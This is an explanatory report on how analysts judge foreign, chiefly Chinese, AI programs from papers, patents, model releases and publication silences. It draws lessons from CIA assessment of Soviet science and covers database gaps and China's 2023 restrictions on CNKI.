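# Publications, patents and silence as evidence of foreign AI programs

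## What open publications can show about a foreign AI program

Open-source assessment of a foreign AI program uses material that the program's own people made public to judge how far the program has progressed. "Open source" is used here as intelligence analysts use it, to mean anything an outsider can lawfully get, rather than in the programmer's sense. The material includes scientific papers, patents, computer code and the AI models themselves. Part of the work is bibliometrics, the measurement of research by counting papers, authors, affiliations and citations. The rest is mostly reading the material. Analysts want to estimate what the program can do and to have some warning if it starts, drops or hides a line of research.

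Under the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, several agencies must monitor foreign frontier AI projects, those at or near the best capability of the day, as researchers at IAPS, a policy institute, noted. The US Department of Defense had earlier asked the RAND Corporation for a quick way to compare countries in any field of science using public data. Schmid built one from papers and patents in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) proposed a "watchboard" in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a standing list of warning signs that analysts would check against papers, news and the Chinese internet. Most of this work concerns China.

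### The kinds of material

| Material | What it is | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal paper | An article that outside referees have approved | A finished result, its authors' employers and often their funders, usually long after the work |
| Conference paper | A refereed paper for a scientific meeting, a major outlet in AI | Which problems a group works on, and with whom |
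| Preprint | A paper posted publicly before or without peer review | The same, often months earlier, without a referee's check |
| Technical report | A developer's own account of a model, outside the journals | How the developer built and tested the model, as far as it cares to tell |
| Patent | A legal claim to an invention, with a public description | What an organisation expects to use or sell |
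| Code | The programs that train or run a model | How a method works in practice, and on which chips |
| Model weights | The trained parameters, the numbers that fix how a model responds | What the model can do, since outsiders can run it |

Papers are good evidence of where a country puts its effort, but much weaker evidence of how well its AI works. CSET's *Counting AI Research* treats the number of papers in an area as a sign of interest or focus. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* found Chinese groups unusually prominent in computer vision and in the use of AI for surveillance and industry, and American groups in new deep-learning algorithms and in AI ethics and safety.

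Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it instead of relying on the developer's claims. The files released with the weights can also reveal more than the launch announcement did. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. People who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model.

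### From the work to the evidence

Research reaches an analyst's chart in four steps: researchers do the work, they write it up, their organisation releases the result, and the analyst's database captures it. The time from the first step to the last is the disclosure lag. Any of the steps can fail, but an outsider sees only the result, which is fewer papers than last year, or none.

In the June 2024 edition of OpenAlex, a free catalogue of the world's scholarly papers, China's recorded output across all fields of science grew fast from 2000, drew level with America's in 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016. Some 301 Chinese institutions with papers in 2011 had none in 2016. The drop has several possible explanations. China might have cut its research, its scientists might have kept working but stopped writing papers, the government might have forbidden them to publish, or the catalogue might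 have stopped including their papers.

The fall in Chinese papers in OpenAlex between 2011 and 2016 came from a change in the database's coverage. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found steady Chinese growth over the period in two commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus. They also checked whether OpenAlex had mistaken foreign institutions for Chinese ones and later corrected the error, but the 50 most productive of the 301 institutions that vanished from the data were all in China. Journals that OpenAlex covered in 2011 but not in 2016 had supplied about 41% of the 2011 total, and 92% of the papers in those journals had come from CNKI, China's largest national database of publications. CNKI accounted for 60 to 70% of the Chinese papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011, but only 1.6% in 2016. When Zheng and colleagues excluded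 the CNKI papers, the fall disappeared.

The catalogue still has gaps. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index that draws on OpenAlex, shows the share of AI papers with no known country rising to 39.3% for 2024 and attributes this to a probable change in the records. An analyst is likely to suspect the database when hundreds of institutions vanish together, but the same fault is much harder to spot when it removes one laboratory.

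An expected model may be missing from a download site because the work slowed or because the company withheld a finished model, and the site alone does not show which. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had delayed its releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. If that is right, its work had slowed. The same month, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, after China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft ban on exporting some AI tools. Alibaba had finished that model but withheld the weights.

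The place where a developer's findings are published can also change. Z.ai used to keep a public list of the software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had identified. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the list then disappeared from the company's website, which now directs readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. The change does not suggest that the model stopped finding vulnerabilities.

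Outsiders know least about whether research gets written up. ETO's *Research Almanac*, a free tool for following research trends, warns that military and commercial researchers may keep their work out of open sources or never write it up. It adds that ETO has no way of knowing how much of this hidden research exists or how it would change the Almanac's figures.

### Who publishes in China, and why

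Whether work gets through the middle two steps depends a good deal on who did it. Stanford HAI attributes about 55% of Chinese AI papers in 2024 to universities, 25% to government institutions and 18% to companies, excluding papers whose authors' affiliations it could not establish.

University researchers publish because their careers depend on it, and in China sometimes because they were paid to. Schmid cites research finding that direct cash incentives appear to have led to a glut of low-quality papers. Universities also supply companies with researchers. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* describes Tsinghua University in Beijing as a hub for start-ups such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu. A Tsinghua scientist who stops publishing may have joined one of these companies.

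Company labs such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai publish models more than science, and their motives are mostly commercial. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which free weights and low prices attract users, whose adaptations help the developers improve the next version. By March 2026, outsiders had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Another attraction, according to Homeland Security News Wire, is that open-weight models can be distributed abroad without an export licence.

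These reasons can stop applying even as the labs keep improving. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for openness in a July 2026 speech and then immediately called for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. If it favors control, the supply of downloadable Chinese models could shrink in a year when Chinese models got better.

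State laboratories often work with both universities and companies. Pengcheng Laboratory joined Baidu, the search company, to build ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model with 260 billion parameters. In 2021, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a general AI platform in Wuhan, together with Huawei and a local development zone. Hannas and colleagues found both projects in public sources. Such laboratories presumably announce results to justify their budgets, as publicly funded laboratories do everywhere, which gives them a motive to exaggerate as well as to disclose.

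The institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also publish, though presumably more selectively. Hannas and colleagues cite scholars at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences who had called in print by 2018 for more research on very capable AI for weapons. Such an article is good evidence of what some officers want, but little evidence of what any military laboratory has built. Military and civilian research are also hard to separate, because several civilian-run universities do a great deal of defence research and publish heavily. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, for example, had 701 AI papers in CNKI for 2020.

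### Three different questions

People who argue about Chinese AI often use evidence about one of three questions to answer another: how much research the country does, how good its best models are, and whether it is running a secret effort.

Papers and patents are evidence of how much research a country does, and by that measure China is ahead. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI papers at nearly 36%. But CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* cautions that research is only one input to innovation, and that publication is less common in fields where companies or militaries dominate.

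A count of AI papers mostly measures the work of people who are not building the best models. Companies produced over 90% of the world's notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but they account for under a fifth of Chinese AI papers. The same Stanford chapter shows that China leads in papers and patent grants, while the United States leads China in notable models by 50 to 30. (Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter gives 59 to 35.) SCSP noted that American output of AI papers and patents had begun to slip as the big companies became more secretive. It would be odd to read that decline as a loss of capability.

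The best evidence of the quality of a country's top models is the models themselves. Kyle Chan told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that China's best models trailed America's by several months or more. In November, Tom's Hardware put the lag at up to nine months, with the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scoring 47 points on a widely used index and the leading American one, Claude Fable 5.2, scoring 65. These figures compare only released models, and a developer may be able to build a better model than it has released.

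A good model also doesn't prove that a country does much AI research of its own. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. American firms accuse Chinese labs of relying heavily on it, and several of those labs deny the accusation. Schmid says his own method measures a country's ability to advance a field and leaves out whatever the country gets by trade, transfer or theft.

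Neither kind of evidence settles whether a country has a secret program, even if its open literature is huge and its public models are excellent. Schmid warns that his method may fail in fields like nuclear physics, where much of the progress is secret. The best-known inference from silence, which the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made in a 1942 letter to Stalin, was in that field. The watchboard that Hannas and colleagues drew up also includes other signs, such as new buildings, concentrations of computing power, suspicious purchases and movements of known researchers. It still lists the "disappearance" of significant researchers or lines of research, and how much a disappearance shows depends on some simple arithmetic.

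### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose a friend who normally answers messages within the hour has been silent all day, and you wonder whether she is angry with you. Say she is angry on 1 day in 100, and on those days she ignores you 80% of the time. On other days she is silent 10% of the time, because she is busy or her battery is flat. Over 1,000 days there will be 10 angry days, 8 of them silent, and 990 ordinary days, 99 of them silent. She is angry on 8 of the 107 silent days, so the chance that she is angry today is about 7%.

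The 1 in 100 is the base rate, how often something happens in general, before you look at the case in hand. The 99 silent days without anger are false alarms, if you took each one for a quarrel. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 80% divided by 10%, or 8. To combine them, multiply the odds you started with by the ratio:

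1 to 99 × 8 = 8 to 99

A ratio of 8 is respectable evidence, but the friend is still probably not angry, because anger was rare to begin with. With a touchier friend, who is angry one day in five, the same silence would put the probability of anger at two in three.

When a laboratory stops publishing, the 10% is hard to estimate because it depends on how often researchers go quiet for ordinary reasons. The cases above include a new employer, a shortage of chips, a draft export rule and a broken database feed. If the ordinary reason would have produced the silence anyway, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the silence is almost no evidence. This was true of the 301 Chinese institutions in OpenAlex. Several silences also aren't necessarily stronger evidence than one. If your friend's phone is broken, her failure to text and her failure to call are one piece of evidence. Similarly, if a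 company decides to stop sharing its work, its missing papers, code and weights are one piece of evidence.

Hannas and colleagues describe AI research at Xiamen University that seemed to have disappeared but was continuing in the open. Hugo de Garis ran an artificial-brain project there from 2008 until it ended in 2011, and a 2017 survey of the world's projects on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the breadth of a human mind) dropped Xiamen from its list. An analyst might have concluded that the work had become secret. When Hannas and colleagues searched in 2021, they found a busy new AI institute at the university, 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent, and papers on general AI whose numbers had fallen and then recovered. They concede that they found no "hot" program, and much of their evidence is circumstantial.

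Analysts can also make the opposite error and miss an important development. Hannas and colleagues had followed Chinese AI for years but failed to notice Wuhan. One school at Wuhan University ranked first in China for AI papers in CNKI in 2015 and second in 2020, but it was a school of information management, so the count alone is weak evidence of advanced AI. Grants to two professors at another Wuhan university were a better clue. The professors received $10.2 million and $2.8 million for brain mapping from a national fund whose other grants for AI and brain research averaged under $120,000. Hannas and colleagues had seen those grants in 2020 and set them aside as an outlier.

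## How Cold War intelligence services read Soviet science

American intelligence agencies spent the Cold War trying to assess Soviet physics and electronics, as analysts now try to assess Chinese AI. They collected Soviet journals, abstracted or translated them, asked scientists to evaluate the work, and compared those evaluations with aerial photographs, intercepted signals and any other evidence they had. The US government has since declassified many of the records, including some embarrassing ones.

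### Getting the journals

Around the end of the Second World War, US Army staff began searching captured German and Russian documents for Soviet weapons research, and a joint Army and Navy center did the same with Japanese ones. The CIA offices that took over this work turned to current Soviet journals once they had exhausted the captured documents. Bagnall recalls in *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes*, a confidential CIA account from the late 1950s, that the journals contained a surprising amount about research in progress but "virtually nothing" about its technical application.

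At first there were few Soviet journals to read. In *Soviet Science*, an article for the US National Security Agency (NSA), Sinkov explained that Soviet secrecy rules were much stricter than American ones and let out much less information. Soviet publishers also printed some material in such small editions that copies rarely left the country. NSA's *Soviet Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence* mentions one magazine that foreigners in the USSR could hardly "buy, borrow or steal".

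The Soviet government then relaxed its restrictions, and the number of Soviet scientific journals available to American agencies rose from 87 in 1952 to 165 in 1954 and 328 by 1956. A count of the articles that reached Washington would have suggested that Soviet science had grown nearly fourfold in four years, but most of that increase came from a change in what the government released. The vanished Chinese institutions in OpenAlex can cause the same kind of error in the opposite direction. The agencies seem to have understood the problem. According to Bagnall, they had a standing committee that watched for changes in what the Soviets released and tried to anticipate them.

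### Abstracts, digests and translations

Few Americans could read the Soviet publications that arrived. Soviet journals had stopped printing abstracts in English and French. *Soviet Science* notes that American universities generally required science graduate students to know two foreign languages, but that very few accepted Russian as one of them.

From August 1947 the CIA abstracted every article it could get and translated in full only those that some agency needed. When the supply grew, the CIA and the Air Force together picked 58 journals of special interest and abstracted them from cover to cover. That arrangement ended in April 1956, because far more than 58 journals now mattered and the agencies wanted different things. The Air Force wanted everything in the important journals, and was soon abstracting 137 of them in full on file cards. Other agencies didn't have the staff to sort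 tens of thousands of cards a year, so the CIA screened every Soviet scientific periodical for them and issued a digest twice a month. The digest covered atomic energy, guided missiles, electronics, and atomic, biological and chemical warfare, along with news of Soviet scientists and institutes.

A second CIA digest covered the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. It appeared under the Department of Commerce's name because the CIA didn't want to make its interest public.

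A digest is much quicker to read than a drawer of cards, but the screeners have to know what to look for. They could recognise a paper on rocket fuel but were more likely to miss a mathematical result whose use nobody had yet thought of, such as the one central to the stealth case below.

Bagnall estimated that translating everything would have meant 1.5 million pages a year and cost over $6 million, if the government could have found enough linguists. He didn't think it was worth doing, because analysts could not have coped with that much material. Machine translation has since removed most of the cost, but someone still has to decide which pages matter.

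Much of the translation was done openly, for American scientists as well as spies. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health paid to translate some 30 to 40 journals in full. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, translated Soviet abstracts in chemistry, physics and biology into English. Readex's *Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS)*, a publisher's description of the office's reports from 1957 to 1995, lists books, journals and newspapers among the material and describes the Cold War reports as mostly translations without analysis.

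*Soviet Atomic Energy* (1978), the complete English edition of the Russian journal *Atomnaya Energiya*, shows how slow a good translation was. Declassified CIA files include a copy of the January 1978 issue. The publisher received advance copies under an agreement with the Soviet copyright agency, but still told subscribers to expect each issue about six months after the Russian original. The January issue came out in July but kept its January date, so the printed dates don't show the delay.

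A paper had to pass the Soviet censor before publication, so six months was only the last part of the disclosure lag. Professional abstracting services such as Chemical Abstracts took six to eighteen months after publication to summarize a paper.

The journals also carried news of people. The same issue of *Soviet Atomic Energy* marks a scientist's sixtieth birthday, lists the editorial board and reports on a meeting of a Soviet-American commission on fusion. The CIA had been responsible for following the careers of Soviet scientists since 1948, and it kept a card index of Soviet scientific institutions. Its analysts could learn from a birthday notice where someone worked, or at least that he was still alive and in favour.

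### Asking outside scientists

Translators could put a paper into English but usually couldn't judge whether it was any good. In *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, Smith describes how several Boston scientists who worked on American weapons approached the CIA in late 1950 because they were worried about how little it knew about the Soviet equivalents. They became an advisory panel to the Office of Scientific Intelligence, which the CIA had set up in 1948. Three of them, James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, later became the first three presidential science advisers.

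By the 1980s the US government had a regular way to assess foreign science, the Foreign Applied Sciences Assessment Center (FASAC), which asked small groups of American scientists active in a field to review the foreign work in it. *Soviet Space Science Research* (Lanzerotti, Henry and colleagues, 1986) came from a panel of eight from Bell Laboratories, NASA, the US Geological Survey, universities and aerospace companies. The panel members already knew the Soviet papers and many of the scientists who wrote them, and for the report they also read the popular press and official news releases.

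The panel judged Soviet theoretical work in astronomy and astrophysics to be excellent, but found that Soviet scientists had made few discoveries through observation. A count of papers would have missed this difference because it would have combined theoretical and observational work. The panel also guessed that much of the Soviet work in the life sciences and on the Sun's effects on the Earth served a plan for people to live in near-Earth space for long periods.

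Other panels worked in much the same way. FASAC's *Climate research in the former Soviet Union*, by a group of six, found the quality of Soviet work mixed. FASAC's *The Soviet applied information sciences in a time of change*, which included artificial intelligence, combined earlier panel reports with expert judgement and other public sources. It also tried to estimate how the political reforms then under way would affect Soviet research.

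These panels could judge only the work that the Soviet authorities released and the people they allowed to meet foreigners. However well the panels knew the field, they could learn little about a laboratory whose staff neither published nor travelled. This blind spot was probably worst in military research. In October 1978 the CIA invited five outside specialists to dinner with its director to discuss why the Soviet Union lagged behind the West in nearly every area of science and technology despite massive spending. The CIA said in the invitation that the Soviets performed relatively better in the military sector than in the civilian one. If so, the open literature left out much of the Soviets' strongest work, and a panel that generalised from it would have underrated them.

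### Checking the literature against other evidence

Before the CIA had much hard evidence, its reports on Soviet weapons could be little more than extrapolation. Smith cites an October 1949 memorandum on Soviet air-to-air missiles, whose basic data came from missiles the Germans had been developing. In the following decades, U-2 aircraft and later satellites photographed test sites, sensors measured explosions, and receivers picked up telemetry, the instrument readings a missile radios back during a test.

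Smith found no dispute among the agencies in a 1959 estimate of Soviet missile and space capabilities, but by October 1964 they disagreed about the capabilities of Soviet intercontinental missiles and the number of sites. He attributes the change mainly to the agencies having more data to interpret. They may have agreed in 1959 only because none of them had enough evidence to object.

#### Sputnik's frequencies

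The Soviets published technical details of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, before they launched it on 4 October 1957. The June 1957 issue of *Radio*, a Soviet magazine for amateurs, announced that the satellite would carry two transmitters of about one watt each, on frequencies of about 20 and 40 megahertz. The transmitters would send alternating dashes lasting between 0.05 and 0.7 seconds. The international plan for satellites had called for 108 megahertz, so anyone who wanted to hear Sputnik needed different equipment.

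Hardly anyone in the West prepared. NSA blamed Americans for failing to act on the change, or perhaps even to notice it. Wireless World's *Artificial Satellites of the Earth* (1957) criticized the British just as strongly, since they could get *Radio* at home and their Royal Society had received official notice of the frequencies in August. The British had assumed an American satellite would go up first. Radio astronomers at Cambridge had to adapt a telescope built for 38 megahertz.

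The magazine was right. Sputnik transmitted on 20.005 and 40.002 megahertz, in pulses of about 0.3 seconds. NSA's article gives a sensible reason to trust such sources: people who worked in communications wrote to inform others in the field, so they had little reason to distort, apart from a small "bragging factor". If *Radio* had printed the wrong frequencies, Soviet amateurs would have missed the signal too.

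#### The launch date

The intelligence agencies did better at predicting the Sputnik launch. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, argue that it surprised the public but not the government. Their article appeared in the CIA's own journal and favours the agency, but it quotes enough documents for a reader to disagree. In a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgement, the agencies concluded in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In another estimate in March 1957, they concluded that the Soviets could do so that year.

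The agencies had much more trouble turning Soviet statements into a date:

- **April 1956:** Leonid Sedov, a leading Soviet space scientist, said that his country's satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. CIA staff thought that he might be admitting to difficulties, or trying to make the Americans relax.
- **August 1956:** CIA analysts considered a remark by Soviet delegates that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes of launch. They took this to mean the Kapustin Yar missile range, which American radar watched. Sputnik in fact went up from Tyuratam, a different site, where U-2 photographs showed missile activity by May 1957.
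- **June 1957:** A Soviet scientist told the press that the launch would come "in the next few months". A CIA weekly summary reported this with caution, since official Soviet announcements at a recent conference had added nothing new.
- **July 1957:** Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, wrote that the evidence was too thin to give even a probability for the date. Twelve days later a CIA report quoted a Soviet scientist as saying "this September or October", which was correct.
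- **30 September 1957:** A Soviet scientist at a conference in Washington said that the satellite was still undergoing tests. The CIA's report left the impression that no launch was near. Sputnik was in orbit four days later.

The CIA's introduction to its declassified Sputnik papers claims that the agency's scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. The documents that Ryan and Keeley quote from that summer are more tentative.

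Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled trying to warn policymakers about the planned Soviet satellite launch. In July 1957 she urged Colonel Jack White, who headed a committee on scientific intelligence, to send them what her unit had learned. By her account, White refused because he did not believe anything the Soviets said publicly. She bet him a case of champagne that the satellite would go up, and won. She may have remembered the intelligence as arriving earlier than it did. She recalled having the launch window by May, but the earliest such report that Ryan and Keeley could find dates from July.

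White's rule would have protected him from Soviet propaganda, but it also made him discard correct information. He should have asked what each speaker stood to gain and whether other evidence fitted the statement. By the summer of 1957 the CIA had the Soviet statements and signs of activity at the missile sites. The activity could have meant preparations for a satellite launch or for a long-range missile test, and the Soviets did test such a missile in August. The public statements could have helped the CIA tell the two apart.

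A CIA review in 1958 acknowledged that the agency had said the Soviets *could* orbit a satellite in 1957, and was proud when they did, but had never predicted that they *would*. An internal post-mortem found that the March estimate was based more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

Long-range plans were weaker evidence than technical instructions. In 1987 the CIA's foreign press service used Soviet newspapers and scientific literature to describe an ambitious series of space missions planned for the next 25 years, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The Federation of American Scientists later drew attention to the assessment.

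### The Soviet mathematics behind American stealth

The most useful result of reading Soviet science may have been a method for calculating how objects scatter radio waves, rather than any prediction of what the Soviets would build. Ufimtsev (1962) described the method in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*. To hide an aircraft from radar, a designer needs to know its radar cross section, a measure of how large it appears to a radar. Existing approximations treated each patch of the surface as part of an endless flat sheet, which gives poor answers near an edge. Ufimtsev worked out the additional scattering from the edges, which a designer could add to the reflection from the surfaces.

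The Soviet authorities allowed the book to be published in Moscow, and the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated it in 1971. Denys Overholser, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, then found the useful part deep inside the text, which his boss, Ben Rich, remembered as a long and dense technical paper. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) quotes Rich's account, in which Overholser says the method would let Lockheed calculate the reflections from a wing's surface and edges and combine them into an accurate total. Lockheed used the method in the F-117 stealth fighter, and Northrop later used it in the B-2 bomber.

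The translation took nine years to appear, and its value still depended on an engineer with the right problem finding it. A CIA digest that summarised Soviet work on missiles and electronics would probably have given the book a few lines at most.

The book was, if anything, misleading evidence of Soviet capability. The Americans built the first stealth aircraft, though a reader who understood the book's use might have expected the Soviet Union to do so, since it had the theory and the theorist. A country can publish an important method without being the first to exploit it, and its censors may release the method because they don't see its use either.

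### What still applies to AI

Soviet journals depended on the state, so when the number available rose from 87 to 328, an analyst could reasonably look for a single policy change behind the increase. No single office decides what Chinese AI researchers release. The Chinese state can still tighten the rules, as its draft export ban shows, so its release policy is still worth watching. Analysts now have to watch company policies as well.

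Soviet scientists published mostly at home. The Scientist's *Are Soviet Scientists Publishing Abroad?* found that 17% of the Soviet articles surveyed appeared in non-Soviet journals in both 1984 and 1987. Chinese AI developers, by contrast, put many of their models on Hugging Face, where foreigners can download them within minutes of release.

Quick access to foreign research matters because AI moves much faster than reactor physics did. If China's best public models are at most nine months behind, a six-month wait like the one for *Soviet Atomic Energy* would equal most of the gap an analyst was trying to measure. Preprints and downloadable models largely remove the wait after release, but they don't shorten the months when a company keeps a finished model to itself.

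The biggest difference between Soviet science and AI today is who does the work. In the Soviet Union, state institutes did the research and wrote the papers, and there was no equivalent of private AI companies. The best AI models come from companies, so an analyst who followed the Cold War procedure and read the leading institutes' journals from cover to cover would learn a lot about Chinese AI research but might miss the companies at the front of it. Those companies want customers, though, so they often let outsiders use their best products, which Soviet missile designers did not do for the CIA.

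Expert panels would still help, and they could test a model as well as read papers. They would have less evidence to check a secret program against, though. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive debris and a missile test gives off telemetry, but a training run produces no comparable signal that an outsider could use to judge how good the model is. Photographs of a large data center can show that someone has the means to train one.

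## Getting hold of Chinese research

American agencies obtained more Soviet journals as the Cold War went on, but foreigners who study Chinese AI have been losing access to material. In April 2023 the Chinese database CNKI closed several of its collections to them. It later reopened most of these, but some Western analysts no longer get the bulk data they used for counting Chinese papers.

### Combining the databases

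No database covered both the Chinese and the English literature when *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* appeared in 2018, and none seems to today, so analysts combine several.

| Source | What it covers | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | A commercial selection of established journals | Chinese-language journals, preprints |
| Scopus | A similar but larger commercial selection | Chinese-language journals, preprints |
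| Dimensions | More journals than Web of Science or Scopus, including smaller national ones | Work published only in Chinese |
| OpenAlex | Journals, conference papers and preprints, all free to copy | Most of China's core journals |
| arXiv | Preprints that authors post themselves, nearly all in English | Anything the authors choose not to post |
| CNKI | Over 10,000 Chinese journals, plus theses, proceedings and yearbooks | Papers that Chinese researchers publish abroad |
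| Wanfang | Chinese journals, from a company with state backing | Some core journals, and papers published abroad |

The choice of database matters even for papers in English. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) pooled three databases and found 1.73 million AI articles in English from 2010 onwards. Web of Science had 48% of them, Dimensions had 65%, and Microsoft Academic Graph, which has since closed, had 90%. The dates when China overtook the European Union and the United States in highly cited AI papers varied by one to three years depending on the database.

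Combining databases also produces duplicates. CSET and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) maintain a merged collection of over 280 million articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the merging software treats two records as the same article if they match on enough details, such as the title and the year. If one database has the title in Chinese and another has it in English, the software may count one paper as two.

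### Chinese journals in OpenAlex

OpenAlex is now one of the five sources of ETO's collection. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares its coverage of Chinese-language work with Wanfang's. Of the 1,987 Chinese-language journals in Peking University Library's guide to core journals, OpenAlex had 734, or 37%, and only 24% of the articles in those 734. If the missing journals are about as large as the others, OpenAlex has roughly 9% of the articles in China's core journals.

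The gap in OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese articles isn't closing. More than 94% of the Chinese articles that Zhang and colleagues found there came from Microsoft Academic Graph, and OpenAlex has added few since that catalogue closed in 2021.

One of the study's authors works at Wanfang, which let the team search the company's whole database. An outsider probably couldn't repeat the comparison. Wanfang also has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is incomplete, although Zheng and colleagues also found gaps in OpenAlex.

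Even the Chinese articles in OpenAlex are hard to find, because OpenAlex identifies a paper's language from its title and abstract, which Chinese journals often print in English as well. When Zheng and colleagues checked a random sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labelled as English, 99% were in Chinese. They found only 5,140 papers labelled as Chinese from 2000 to 2023. An analyst who trusted the labels would greatly underestimate how much Chinese scientists publish in Chinese.

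### How much appears only in Chinese

The best estimate of how much Chinese research is published in Chinese comes from Li, Zheng and Ni (2024), in *The anglicization of science in China*. They used the publication lists that researchers must submit at the end of projects funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the government's main funder of natural science and engineering. The lists must include publications in every language, so they aren't limited to what Western databases cover. The sample covered 183,457 projects awarded from 2010 to 2015 and about 2.2 million publications, of which 33.8% were in Chinese.

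Li and colleagues then used language-processing software to look for Chinese papers that closely resembled English ones. They found only a minor overlap, so most of the Chinese papers had no English version that a foreigner could read instead. When two papers did match closely, the Chinese one tended to come out first.

These figures cover all the sciences, not just AI, and the projects are among China's better ones. The Chinese-language share is higher in broader counts. For 2020, China's science ministry counted about 452,000 papers in domestic journals, mostly in Chinese, and 553,000 in the mostly English journals of the Science Citation Index, part of Web of Science. For 2023, a Chinese scientific association counted 997,300 articles in Chinese-language science journals and 728,700 by Chinese researchers in Science Citation Index journals. The two bodies may have counted differently,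 so these figures don't establish a trend.

The Chinese share may well have risen since, though. The projects that Li and colleagues studied had finished by around 2020, when Xi Jinping urged scientists to write their papers "on the soil of the motherland" and the government discouraged universities from judging researchers by their Science Citation Index papers.

Western databases cover Chinese work in applied engineering especially poorly. OpenAlex has 70% of the core journals in biology but only 34% of those in industrial technology and 24% of those in aerospace. Li and colleagues found that projects in natural science and engineering used English more than those in social science did, so the gap isn't due to engineers preferring Chinese.

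The evidence on military and security research is thinner. Zhang and colleagues sorted the core journals into 19 subjects, none of which is military science. CNKI does hold papers from defence universities, and the Chinese government seems to think foreigners could learn something from the database. According to the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*, China's internet regulator began investigating CNKI in June 2022 because it held "sensitive information" on major projects and core technologies.

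### How CNKI closed and partly reopened

CNKI holds more than 90% of China's scholarly publications, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). From 1 April 2023 it cut foreign users off from theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national census. The cut was uneven, since readers at Hong Kong Baptist University would keep access to journals and even theses, according to the HKBU Library notice *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023).

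CNKI told the Hong Kong library that it had to comply with the Measures for Security Assessment of Cross-border Data Transfers, in force since September 2022. CrossAsia's *Service Unterbrechungen bei vier CNKI Datenbanken* (2023), a notice from a German library service, also described a legal review, after which CNKI hoped to restore access. Times Higher Education reported an apparent directive from the security services. Both accounts could be true. But the census contains no AI research, so a general rule on data exports explains the choice of databases better than an attempt to hide AI research does.

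CNKI expected the suspension to last three to six months, but it lasted about a year. *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024), a list from CNKI's overseas distributor East View, shows the proceedings, yearbooks and census back by March 2024. Dissertations in the humanities, social sciences and economics were available for testing by then. Those in science and engineering, which matter more to an AI analyst, came back later. Stanford Libraries' *Chinese electronic resources* dates the return of doctoral dissertations and master's theses to April 2024. In East View's list for that month, CNKI's patent database still appears to be suspended.

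Other Chinese data services closed to foreigners in the same period. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) discusses CNKI together with Qichacha and Tianyancha, which sell company records, and Wind, which sells financial data. An analyst might use the company records to find out who owns an AI start-up. One researcher told the South China Morning Post that his colleagues had lost access to other research platforms too, and that the providers had cited only "relevant rules and regulations".

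The reopening helped people who wanted to read a particular thesis. But counting papers requires millions of records, and Chinese databases had restricted bulk copying long before 2023. CSET had included CNKI in its merged collection to count Chinese-language AI research. ETO now reports that it and "many other organizations outside China" can no longer get the Chinese journals included in earlier versions of the collection.

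The loss shows in the collection's titles. In 2020 about 14% of its documents had Chinese titles, according to figures in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021). In the current version, Japanese is the most common title language after English, at 5%, so the Chinese share can't be higher than that. The comparison is rough because the collection has changed in other ways too.

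### Partner libraries, old copies and machine translation

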